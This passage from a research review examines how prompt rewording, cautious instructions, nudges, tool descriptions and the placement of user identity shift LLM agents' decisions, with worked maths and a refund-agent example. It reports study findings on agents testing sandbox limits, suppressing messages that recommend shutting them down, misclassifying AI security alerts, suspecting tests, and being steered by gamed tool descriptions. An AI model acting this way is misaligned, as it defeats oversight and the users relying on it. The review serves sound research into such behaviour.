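Comparing the rewordings with the original sentences is less reliable, because results can change even when the wording doesn't. In the city-budget folder, Llama was productive in 53% of runs under "Do what you want." and in 80% to 100% under the two rewordings of that sentence. When Kozachek and Srivastava later repeated the original prompt with the same 15 random seeds, Llama's rate rose from 53% to 100%. Chance would rarely produce such a jump, so something in how the provider ran the model may have changed between the two batches. Whatever the cause, a shift of the same size under a rewording can't be attributed to the wording. A developer who compares last month's results for an old prompt with today's results for a new one could mistake this kind of shift for an effect of the new prompt, and can avoid that by running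 both prompts at the same time.

Qwen's results look more like effects of wording that depend on the task. It was productive in half of the college-folder runs and in none of the runs in the other three folders when the prompt included "It is entirely up to you what you do." Its reasoning also changed with the wording. In the college folder, 60% of runs under the original sentence included a statement that it needed an instruction, compared with none under one rewording and all under the other.

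Rewording also changed how often agents tested the limits of their environment, for example by trying to load a blocked software library. In an empty folder, one model's rate fell from around 3 such turns per run to almost none. In the city-budget folder, Llama's rate rose from 0.13 turns per run to between 0.6 and 1.0. Kozachek and Srivastava had found that agents test limits 60% less often when the folder contains real records. Because of these shifts, they claim the 60% figure only for their exact prompts.

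Rewording the prompt changed how often the agents wrote files more than it changed what they wrote. Under all four rewordings and in all four folders, every file Llama wrote was boilerplate, such as a generic template with nothing from the records in it. Qwen never wrote boilerplate, and the files it wrote agreed with the records. Similarly, rewording the refund shop's prompt might change how many claims the agent escalates without changing what it writes when it escalates one.

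### When rewording reverses a comparison

Averages can hide changes in individual cases, as they did with ChatGPT's 500 changed answers. Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026) looked at individual cases in *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models*, a study of simulated people for epidemiology. They had three models generate the behaviour of 224 people who inject drugs, using profiles from a synthetic population of Chicago. Each model did this twice per person, once with stable housing and once homeless. The outputs included the number of injections and overdoses per week. They then repeated everything with a paraphrased prompt and checked whether homelessness still changed each behaviour in the same direction.

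For one model and one outcome, let Δᵢ be profile i's value under homelessness minus its value under stable housing with the original prompt, and let Δ′ᵢ be the same difference with the paraphrase. The share of profiles for which the two prompts agree on the sign is

$$Q = \frac{\#\{\, i : \operatorname{sgn} \Delta_i = \operatorname{sgn} \Delta'_i \,\}}{N}$$

where # counts the profiles whose two signs match and N is 224, the number of profiles. A difference of zero has its own sign, 0, so two zeros match, while a zero and a positive number don't.

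Over nine outcomes, the signs matched in 93.3% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2, 82.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. For single outcomes the range was much wider, from 32.1% to 100%:

| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting in public places | 100% | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| Injections per week | 97.3% | 99.6% | 33.5% |
| Injection partners | 71.4% | 90.6% | 35.3% |
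| Use of others' syringes | 69.6% | 94.6% | 40.2% |
| Overdoses | 49.1% | 100% | 32.1% |

If positive, zero and negative differences were equally common and the two prompts' results were unrelated, the signs would match a third of the time. GPT-OSS-120B does no better than this on overdoses and barely better on injections and partners. It is almost perfectly consistent on public injecting, probably because homelessness raised the share of injections in public by 34 percentage points in its answers, a difference too large for a small wording effect to reverse. Some high scores are weaker evidence of consistency. DeepSeek, for example, scored 100% on overdoses because it assigned zero overdoses to every profile under both housing conditions, which made every difference zero.

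This measure detects only one kind of wording effect. If we treat each profile in each housing condition as a task, and write h for the homeless version and s for the stable one, the equation for p(w,t) has a counterpart here:

$$\Delta(w) = [b(h) - b(s)] + [c(w,h) - c(w,s)]$$

The mean m and the wording effect a(w) cancel out because they are the same in both versions. A paraphrase that raised every figure by the same amount would therefore leave the sign agreement at 100%. Only wording-by-task effects and noise can reverse a sign, so low agreement is evidence that the effect of rewording varies across tasks. The refund shop could run the same test on pairs of claims that differ only in whether there is a receipt, and check whether the missing receipt makes the agent more likely to escalate under both wordings. The test would be good at catching a rewording that affects only some kinds of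 claims, but it could easily miss one that adds eight mistakes per hundred claims of every kind.

Noise is a bigger problem here than in the insider-trading study. Mao and colleagues generated each answer once, relying on temperature 0 to keep repeated answers nearly identical. The experiments at Thinking Machines showed that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee this on a shared server, and small differences have more room to grow in GPT-OSS-120B because it reasons at length before it answers. Some of its mismatches may therefore have nothing to do with the paraphrase. A second run of the original prompt would have shown how often the signs match when the wording stays the same. Mao and colleagues also tested only one paraphrase, and another might have given higher or lower agreement.

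Claude's overdose figures illustrate why more test cases don't solve the problem. Under the original prompt, Claude's simulated people had more overdoses on average when homeless. The researchers redrew the sample of profiles 1,000 times, and the average difference was positive every time. Yet under the paraphrase, the sign of the difference changed for about half of the profiles. Redrawing the sample measures how much a finding depends on which people are in it, but it doesn't measure the effect of rewording, because all 1,000 samples came from answers to the same prompt.

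The models' answers to direct questions changed less with rewording. Mao and colleagues also asked the models how pairs of variables are related, for example whether homelessness goes with more overdoses. Claude and DeepSeek each gave the same answer under a paraphrase for 31 of 32 pairs, and GPT-OSS-120B did so for 28 of 32. The models could state a relationship consistently but still apply it inconsistently when they generated people's behaviour. Checking that the refund agent can state the escalation rule under several wordings therefore doesn't show that it will escalate the same claims under each one.

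No variant led GPT-OSS-120B to break the law in the insider-trading study, but here it has the worst record of the three models. DeepSeek was among the erratic models in that study and is the steadiest here, although the two studies used slightly different versions of it. So a model's steadiness under rewording depends on the decision, particularly on how close the model is to choosing differently.

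### How rewording compares with other design choices

The choice of model and the amount of context an agent gets can easily matter more than the phrasing of its prompt. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compares these two choices directly, using models in place of human participants in 12 classic psychology and economics experiments. Each model took part in four designs: no description of a participant, an instruction to act as a human participant, that instruction plus demographic details, and all of this plus a full life story. The researchers scored each design by the probability that the simulated and real groups support the same conclusion, namely that an effect is positive, negative or absent.

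For two models and two of the experiments, they also paraphrased the demographic design twice. The paraphrases reworded the role ("Imagine you are a person" in place of "You are participating"), changed the layout of the demographic details, and rephrased the task instructions. Their results, in percentage points of the score, were:

| Model | Experiment | Spread over 3 wordings | Spread over 4 designs |
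|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | Anchoring | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | Views on campus drinking | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Anchoring | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Views on campus drinking | 13.3 | 24.4 |

The design mattered more than the wording in all four rows. Part of the gap arises because there are four designs and only three wordings, and four numbers tend to lie further apart than three. If designs and wordings varied equally, the spread over three wordings would average about 82% of the spread over four designs. It is close to that in the first row, at 75%, but between 16% and 55% in the other rows, so design probably matters more than wording in general for these two models.

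Several of the smaller spreads may be only noise. Liu and colleagues' standard errors for the two models' overall scores imply an error of roughly 4.6 points for an average experiment. With that error, three copies of the *same* prompt would have a spread of nearly 8 points, more than three of the four paraphrase results. Only DeepSeek's 13.3-point spread on campus drinking is clearly larger. It is probably an effect of wording that would recur across runs, but the same paraphrases moved DeepSeek by only 1.3 points on anchoring and Mistral Nemo by at most 6.0 points on either task. A spread also doesn't show which paraphrase scored higher, so the table can't show whether one paraphrase was better than another in both experiments.

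Kozachek and Srivastava's results fit the same ordering. Under the open-ended prompts, the share of productive runs ranged from 0% for one model to 90% for another. Replacing those prompts with an explicit request for a summary file raised the average over ten models from 18.7% to 86.0%. Both differences are larger than the 37.5 points between Llama's two "no task" sentences. But changing the request doesn't always have a large effect. The sentence "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing" points the agent to the material and hints that there is work to do, yet the average for nine models barely changed, at 19% compared with 17%.

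Even when wording matters less than the choice of model, it can change which model looks better. Sclar and colleagues took cases in which one model beat another by at least two points of accuracy under one layout, and checked how often the loser won by at least two points under a different layout. This happened 14% of the time for LLaMA-2-13B and the much larger LLaMA-2-70B, and in about three quarters of those reversals both results were statistically significant. A significant result under one layout therefore doesn't guarantee that the same model will win under another.

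The participant simulations also show how someone comparing designs could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of design. Adding demographic details to the plain role-playing instruction raised the average score over the 12 experiments by 3.4 points. In the campus drinking experiment, just rephrasing the version with demographic details changed DeepSeek's score by almost four times as much. Such changes would partly cancel out over 12 experiments if the paraphrase helped in some and hurt in others. A developer with a single task can't average them out this way, and would need to test several wordings of each design before attributing a gain of a few points to the design.

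## Which wordings push agents in a consistent direction?

Telling an agent how cautious or independent to be, or which option is the default, usually shifts its decisions in the suggested direction. This direction is similar in most models tested. Instructions about manner, such as a request not to flatter, have less reliable effects.

Most of the studies behind these findings compare prompts that differ by several sentences, but the shop's edit from "Escalate unclear cases" to "Escalate only truly unclear cases" adds two words. The studies are therefore better evidence for the direction of such an edit's effect than for its size.

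### Instructions to be cautious

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested a prompt that tells a model to hold back. The model reads a clinical note and decides whether it contains a medical error. The notes come in pairs that differ by one sentence, which is right in one note and wrong in the other. The model sees each note alone.

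The neutral system prompt casts the model as a skilled doctor reviewing the text. The conservative one casts it as a conservative reviewer, tells it to flag only significant errors that the text clearly supports, and asks it to prefer "no error" when a note is incomplete or ambiguous. Fifteen open models judged notes from four test sets under both prompts. Averaged over the models at temperature 0, their results were:

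| Test set | Notes flagged, neutral | Notes flagged, conservative | Balanced accuracy, neutral | Balanced accuracy, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDEC (English) | 85% | 50% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| MedErrBench (English) | 92% | 66% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| MedErrBench (Chinese) | 75% | 40% | 54.5% | 52.8% |
| MedRECT (Japanese) | 77% | 63% | 53.8% | 52.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty notes that a model flags and the share of correct notes that it clears. Guessing scores 50%.

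In MEDEC, the models became no better at telling faulty notes from correct ones, even though the share of notes they flagged fell from 85% to 50%, close to the 52% that contain an error. They flagged 53% of the faulty notes instead of 89%, and 46% of the correct notes instead of 82%, so both rates fell by about 35 points.

Signal detection theory, a method long used in psychology, separates this ability from a general readiness to answer yes. If H is the share of faulty notes that a model flags and F is the share of correct notes that it flags, its ability to discriminate is

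$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Under the neutral prompt, MedGemma 27B flagged 84% of the faulty MEDEC notes and 65% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 0.61. Under the conservative prompt it flagged 19% and 8%, for a d′ of 0.53. The wording moved the model's threshold a long way and left its discrimination about where it was.

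The gain on the English MedErrBench notes is mostly a threshold effect too. A model that flags nearly every note has a balanced accuracy close to 50%, however well it can tell notes with errors from correct ones, so raising its threshold can improve its score. MedGemma 27B's balanced accuracy rose from 58% to 68%. If its d′ had stayed the same, the new threshold would have raised it to 65%, and chance could easily account for the other three points in a set of 104 pairs.

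The conservative prompt reduced flags in 54 of the 60 combinations of model and test set. Five of the six exceptions were on the Japanese notes, where Mistral 7B's flag rate rose from 63% to 80%. The same five models also flagged more Japanese notes under the conservative prompt when Zhang and Beheshti sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so noise is unlikely to explain the increase. The effect of the wording seems to depend on the task, although the translation of the prompt may have contributed.

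These models were poor at the task. Thirteen of the 15 got both notes in a pair right less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. GPT-5 mini scored 42% on MEDEC, averaged over the two prompts. A model that understands the notes better might be more selective in applying an instruction to be cautious. The conservative prompt also asked for *significant* errors rather than all errors, so the models may have left some errors unflagged because they were following the instruction.

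A line such as "When unsure, refund" in the refund shop's prompt could work the same way, reducing both needless and necessary escalations.

### Goals, independence and prohibitions

The broadest evidence on directional wording comes from *Propensity Inference*, a study of agents that do things their users wouldn't approve of. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 workplace scenarios for the UK AI Security Institute, each giving the agent an opportunity to do such a thing. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter could misclassify a security alert about AI.

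The researchers varied 12 factors independently of each other and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Some of the factors are lines in the system prompt:

- A goal instruction gives the agent a mission, such as achieving business results, with the remark that "Practical outcomes take priority over abstract principles."
- An independence instruction has five versions, which range from telling the agent to solve problems without "human handholding" to telling it to defer to humans in difficult situations.
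- An anti-misalignment instruction also has five versions. One encourages the agent not to feel constrained by common norms, and another lists behaviour to avoid, such as deception and sabotage.

Other factors change the agent's situation. They include a conflict between its goal and the company's, a threat to replace it, a hint that someone will review its actions, and whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything. The rest include the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and the name of the tag the agent writes its reasoning in.

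To estimate the effect of each factor, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{unsanctioned act}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}))}}$$

Here b is a baseline for the model and scenario, Fᵢ is the version of factor i in a given sample, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the amount that version adds. Changing the version multiplies the odds of an unsanctioned act by e raised to the change in cᵢ. If an instruction doubles the odds, a rate of 5% becomes 9.5% and a rate of 50% becomes 67%. An instruction's effect in percentage points therefore depends on how often the agent misbehaves without it.

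The goal instruction, the goal conflict, the anti-misalignment instruction and the independence instruction had the largest effects. The three instructions are ordinary system-prompt text. The researchers sorted the models into four groups by capability, and each of these instructions mattered in all four. The date and the name of the reasoning tag had very small effects.

The researchers also fitted the regression separately to each of the 253 model-scenario pairs to check whether the effects had consistent directions. Where a goal instruction or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. The system-prompt instructions also mostly shifted behaviour in the direction their wording suggests. Threats were less consistent, and hints of human review were even less so. More irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models but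 reduced it in Meta's.

In these scenarios, a goal instruction such as a mission statement made unsanctioned acts more likely, even though it looks harmless and doesn't call for any. For example, if the shop's system prompt began with a line about maximising business value, the agent might deny or delay refunds that the rules allow.

Goal conflict had especially large effects on the Claude 4.5 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a chip purchase, and the study counts failing to send it as unsanctioned. These models almost always sent the email without a goal conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of all samples, and about three quarters of the samples included a conflict, so its failure rate with a conflict must have been around 70%. But the models often held the email back to ask the user for clarification, a kind of caution that many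 developers would welcome.

Two other features of the design limit how far the estimates apply to deployed agents. The researchers had adjusted the scenarios until models misbehaved, since early versions produced almost no unsanctioned acts. Some models also suspected a test, and Claude Opus 4.5 said it believed or suspected the situation was artificial in 30% of its transcripts that the researchers scanned. The directions of the effects are probably more trustworthy than their sizes, because they held across many pairs of model and scenario.

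### Defaults and suggestions

The way an option is presented can also make it more likely to be chosen, even without an instruction to choose it. Behavioural economists call this a nudge. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared how nudges affect people and eight models, using a game from an earlier psychology experiment. A player picks one of several baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden, and the player can spend points to reveal them one cell at a time before choosing.

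In some games the player could accept a basket labelled as the default. The researchers picked this basket by the same rule whether or not they showed the label, so they could measure the label's effect. The label raised the share of people who chose the basket from 51% to 88%, and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 33% to 99%. With the label, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it almost every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about 90% of the time, close to the rate for people.

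Following the default raised scores here, because the rule for choosing it favoured baskets with many prizes. GPT-4o mini averaged 143 points without the label, which is worse than choosing at random (150), and 180 with it. People's average rose from 161 to 175.

Suggestions were less helpful. In some games the researchers recommended a randomly chosen basket at the start and revealed its largest cell for free. People took this suggestion 37% of the time, and the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. GPT-4o had matched people in the games without a suggestion, with 171 points, but no model averaged more than 159 when one appeared at the start, while people's scores hardly changed. The models' readiness to follow cues, which had helped them when the cue was good, therefore lowered their scores when it was arbitrary.

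The timing of the suggestion also mattered. When it came after the player had picked a basket, people accepted it 34% of the time, compared with 13% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 15% for o3-mini. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of people's games, didn't remove their sensitivity to nudges.

Those models are old, but newer ones show similar behaviour. In the published version of the study, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026), recent reasoning models were sometimes only as sensitive as humans, but this was inconsistent and took a lot of computation. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that shop through a graphical interface. Without a nudge, they chose the target product about 50% of the time. When the interface preselected it, they chose it 92% of the time without reasoning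 and 86% with a high reasoning setting. Social influence, the other nudge in the study, had a larger effect, and more reasoning made agents more susceptible to it. Developers therefore can't rely on reasoning to protect an agent from every kind of cue.

All these nudges were in the task or the interface, so a default in a system prompt might have a different effect. The shop's closest equivalent would be a line such as "By default, pay the refund; escalate if the case is unclear." It states the same rule as before but presents payment as the normal outcome. Judging by the experiments, the agent would probably escalate less often. That would help the shop only if payment is usually the right decision.

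### Tool descriptions

The descriptions of an agent's tools are part of its prompt, so their wording can also steer its choices. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited these descriptions and offered the models each edited tool alongside the original. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool with the right edits over 10 times as often as the same tool with its original description.

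Here the two tools did the same job and differed only in their descriptions. The shop's refund and escalation tools do different jobs, so an edited description should matter less, but it could still change what the agent does with borderline claims. If a developer described the refund tool as "the fast, reliable way to resolve a claim" and gave the escalation tool only a technical label, the agent might pay more of those claims, even though the escalation rule hadn't changed.

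### The same information in the system prompt or the user's message

Moving a fact from the user's message to the system prompt may also change how strongly it affects the answer. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested this by telling six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, such as Christians, socialists or people with a chronic illness. They put this information in either the system prompt or the user's message. The models then described all 50 groups to that user, and a sentiment classifier scored how negative each description was.

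For each group described, the researchers took the gap between its most and least negative descriptions across all the users. They averaged these gaps over the groups, first with the user's identity in the system prompt and then with it in the user message, and subtracted the second average from the first. On the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. For the smaller model from each developer, it was 0.227, 0.062 and −0.003, respectively. In five of the six models, descriptions depended more on the user's identity when it was in the system prompt.

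When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused political centrists of protecting an unequal status quo. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model accused centrists of lacking courage. When the users identified themselves in their own messages, both got a neutral description. Identifying the user in the system prompt made the model adapt more to whoever it was addressing, but it didn't make the model consistently harsher or kinder towards any group.

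Decisions also shifted in a second experiment, in which the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. Neumann and colleagues compared these rankings with the ones the models gave when given no information about the user, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, average agreement was lower when the user's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

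However, the two conditions differed in wording as well as placement. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the group, while the system prompt identified the user and also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity." A model that tailored its answers more in the system-prompt condition may have been following that instruction. Isolating the effect of placement would require identical sentences in both positions. The study is good evidence that a line about the audience can affect decisions on unrelated matters, but weaker evidence that the line's position is responsible for the difference between the conditions.

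In the shop's prompt, such a line might be "You are talking to a loyal customer." It gives no instruction about refunds, but these results are a reason to test whether it changes which claims the agent pays.

### Rules that a developer can check and rules about manner

Some directional instructions barely change behaviour. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's conversations with the rules in its system prompt. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, helped young adults reflect on their careers over four sessions. It took part in two studies with different participants, and the researchers rewrote its prompt between them. Judges validated against human coders labelled all 17,930 turns, 9,317 of them the agent's.

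| What the agent did | Rule in study 1 | Share of turns | Rule in study 2 | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to two sentences | Avoid long responses | 24% | Reply in one or two sentences | 72% |
| Gave advice | Offer suggestions | 20% | None | 8% |
| Praised or reassured | Don't overdo positive feedback | 84% | Don't be overly agreeable | 52% |
| Asked for several answers at once | Ask one question at a time | 39% | No limit | 42% |
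| Challenged the participant | None | 1.1% | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% |

The length cap and the permission to give advice seem to have worked, but the request for challenging questions seems to have had no effect. More than half of the participants in study 2 received no challenges in four sessions. The rule against being agreeable may have had some effect, since praise was less common in study 2, but the agent still praised participants in half of its turns. About 40% of that praise was brief openers such as "Great". Excluding those, the agent praised participants in roughly a third of its turns.

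The study 2 prompt told the agent not to "automatically validate everything", and an agent that praises half the time could be doing so selectively. Nepal and colleagues checked this by grouping the turns according to what the participant had just done. The agent praised participants at almost the same rate, between 48% and 57%, whether they were exploring options, describing a problem, changing their minds or typing a few words. The rate was higher only after participants made a commitment, at 67%. Most of the praise was therefore automatic, which the prompt prohibited.

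An agent may break a rule even when compliance is easy to grade from the output. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, the agent broke the rule "Only ask one question at a time" in 39% of turns, hardly less often than when it had no such rule. Its compliance with the length cap fell from 82% of replies early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only gradable rules, and they advise developers to write such rules. A better reason to write them is that developers can notice when the agent breaks them.

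The comparison between prompts also has limits. The participants in study 1 were local students, and those in study 2 came from a national online panel, so some of the changes in the table may be due to the participants rather than the prompt. The human coders rarely agreed on which turns were challenges, although they agreed that there were very few. GPT-4o is an old model, so a newer one might follow rules about manner more closely.

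An instruction can do harm even when an agent follows it, as when a length limit hurt Claude Code's performance. The career agent's prompt included an instruction to get participants to settle on a goal and a plan. When they declined to choose, it almost always asked again. Participants who received more of these requests reported more doubt about their careers at the end of study 2, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt. Indecisive people naturally got more requests, though, so the requests may not have caused the doubt.

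In the shop's prompt, "Use good judgement with unclear cases" describes how the agent should approach its decisions. The rule "Escalate any claim over $200 that has no receipt" is narrower and will miss some unclear cases, but the shop can check its records and count how often the agent ignores it.

### Emphasis, negation and loss framing

Developers often try to strengthen an instruction with capitals, words such as "must" or "never", or a warning about what will go wrong. Patsakis and colleagues counted emphatic lines in vendors' prompts, and their counts show that practitioners believe in emphasis, but not that it works. OpenAI's suggested phrase "bias towards action" is also a practitioner's recommendation, but it has some experimental support because Järviniemi and colleagues found that similar independence instructions shifted behaviour.

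None of the experiments above changes emphasis or negation alone. Zhang and Beheshti's conservative prompt contains "Do NOT" twice, but it differs from the neutral prompt in several other ways, so the capitals may have had no effect. Both of the career agent's rules about praise were negative, and praise was less common under the firmer one, but the participants had also changed. Negative wording can still work, since most of the anti-misalignment instructions were prohibitions, and these mostly reduced unsanctioned behaviour.

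The threat to replace the agent is the closest these studies come to loss framing, and it had a less consistent effect than a goal instruction. But that threat is quite different from a warning that a wrong refund will cost the company money, and it is hard to guess which way such a warning would push the agent. The shop's agent might escalate more claims to avoid paying a bad one, or refuse claims outright.

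## Why does wording shift a model's decisions in a repeatable way?

A deployed model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) stay fixed after training, so the same prompt gives the same probabilities for the next token in every run, apart from tiny rounding effects. Changing the prompt usually changes those probabilities, and in the same way each time. An edit to the shop's escalation line therefore changes the probability of escalating a given claim until someone edits the line again.

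That explains why wording effects repeat, but not why some are large or why they go in a particular direction. Researchers understand the size of these effects better than their direction.

### Why a small push matters most in a close decision

Suppose the refund agent must either pay a claim or escalate it, and it pays with probability p. The log-odds of paying are

$$L = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With two options and a temperature of 1, L equals the score of "refund" minus the score of "escalate". If an edit raises the score of "refund" by 0.5, it adds 0.5 to L, and the new probability of paying is

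$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L + 0.5)}}$$

The effect of this push depends on how close the decision was:

| Chance of paying before the edit | Log-odds before | Chance after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 0.16% | +0.06 |
| 1% | −4.60 | 1.6% | +0.6 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 15.5% | +5.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 62.2% | +12.2 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 93.7% | +3.7 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99.4% | +0.4 |

For small pushes, the change in probability is about p(1 − p) times the push, where p is the probability before the push. That factor is 0.25 at 50% and 0.01 at 1%. The shop could test its new line on a hundred clear-cut claims, see no change, and then find that the agent pays an additional one in eight borderline claims.

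A push towards paying adds mistakes on claims that need a human and removes them on claims that the agent should pay. The same push on every claim can therefore produce a pattern like rewording B's, where failures rose on some kinds of claim and fell on others, but the average stayed the same.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found this curve in real models. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make certain statements, after showing it up to 128 example answers from a character such as a psychopath. As they added examples, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly, then quickly around 50%, then levelled off. They also steered the model towards the character by adding a vector to its internal activations. The effects of the examples and the vector added up in log-odds, and a formula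 based on this predicted the model's probabilities in settings it hadn't been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.98. The experiment used dozens of examples of conduct rather than a reworded line, and the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The results support the shape of the curve, but they can't show how far any particular edit shifts the log-odds.

### The Taylor account of prompt sensitivity

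It might seem that a rewording with the same meaning should give no push at all. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use calculus to explain why it does. A model converts a prompt into a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and transforms it layer by layer before computing the scores. Let h₀ be the hidden state for the original prompt at some layer, h₁ the hidden state for the reworded prompt, and y a possible next token. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its slope at one point, gives

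$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient, ∇, measures how much the log-probability of y changes when each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so, within this approximation,

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

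A rewording can change the output a lot only if it moves the model's hidden state a long way or the output is sensitive to small changes in that state.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 open models of up to 4 billion parameters, mostly using multiple-choice questions in 12 templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 to about 70, and the bound grew with it. An image classifier they trained for comparison mostly moved pictures of the same kind closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models don't cluster equivalent prompts, so those prompts can produce different outputs.

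They then ran a prompt, replaced its hidden state at one layer with that of a reworded prompt, and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5 4B, the log-probability of the right answer originally differed by an average of 2.49 between the two prompts, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of 2. The difference shrank in all 11 models.

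This confirms that the effect of wording passes through the hidden state, as expected, because the model computes its output from that state. The explanation for the large distances is less certain. The approximation is accurate only when two hidden states are close, but the main finding is that they end up far apart. Hidden-state vectors also tend to get longer in later layers, which would increase the distances between them even if the prompts didn't diverge in any meaningful way. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1, which limits the distances between them to 2, so those distances can't be compared directly with a distance of 70. Only some of the templates end in "Answer:", so part of the measured sensitivity may reflect whether an answer letter comes next at all.

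The account also doesn't explain why a rewording shifts decisions in one direction rather than the other. The sign of the dot product depends on whether the rewording moves the hidden state along the gradient or against it, but the bound discards that sign. A developer would have to run both prompts to recover it, and could then compare the outputs directly. The sign can also vary from claim to claim, because the rest of the prompt affects the hidden states and the gradient. This variation fits wording-by-task effects well, but it doesn't explain why "Escalate only truly unclear cases" should reduce escalations on most claims.

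### Where the shift appears inside the model

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, looked for the parts of a model through which rewording affects its answers. They asked four open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rewrote each statement in up to six ways. Two rewrites reversed the meaning, by adding "not" or using an opposite, and four kept it.

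The models answered each version 30 times, which let the researchers separate the effect of wording from noise. For the four rewrites that kept the meaning, the typical differences between the ratings of the original and the rewrite were:

| Rewrite | Example | Gemma 3 4B (points) | Qwen3 14B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive voice | "Certificates should be requested by organizers" | 1.11 | 0.40 |
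| It-cleft | "It is certificates that organizers should request" | 1.23 | 0.60 |
| Wh-cleft | "What organizers should request is certificates" | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Support verb | "make a request for" in place of "request" | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Two answers from Gemma to the same wording typically differed by only 0.24 to 0.42 points, so noise doesn't explain the shifts in its answers. These figures don't show whether a cleft makes a model more or less favourable. Clefts add emphasis, so they are less neutral than the other two rewrites.

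Rewrites that reversed a statement's meaning caused more errors. When a model clearly took a side on both versions, it should have taken opposite sides, but the smaller Gemma model took the same side in up to 27% of these pairs. A rule that depends on a single "not" is therefore risky, at least in models of this size.

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to locate the effect. They ran the model on the original statement and stored its activations at the last position of the prompt. They then ran it on the rewritten statement, replaced one activation with the stored one, and measured how much of the gap between the two sets of answers disappeared. Replacing a layer's full output closed the most of the gap, especially in the middle and late layers. Replacing only the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward component closed much less.

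This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and observed the result. But it shows which replacements are sufficient to restore the original answer, not where the shift begins. By the late layers, the output at the last position summarises most of what the model has computed, so replacing it would restore the answer wherever the shift began. For the two larger models, the researchers patched only the meaning-reversing rewrites, because the others caused too few reversals. The evidence on meaning-preserving rewording comes from Gemma 3 4B and, for it-clefts, Qwen3 4B.

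### Phrases that a model has learned to associate with conduct

The direction of a push has to come from what the model learned in training. One explanation is that some phrases appeared more often alongside one kind of conduct than another. Bigelow and colleagues formalise this with Bayes' rule. If c is one kind of conduct, c′ is its alternative and x is the text of the prompt, then

$$\ln \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \ln \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \ln \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

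The first term on the right is the model's prior leaning, and the second is the evidence from the text. If a phrase were 1.65 times as common in texts where people pay as in texts where they refer the case upwards, it would add ln 1.65, or about 0.5, to the log-odds of paying, which is the push in the worked example. A phrase could have this effect even if it gave no instruction about payment.

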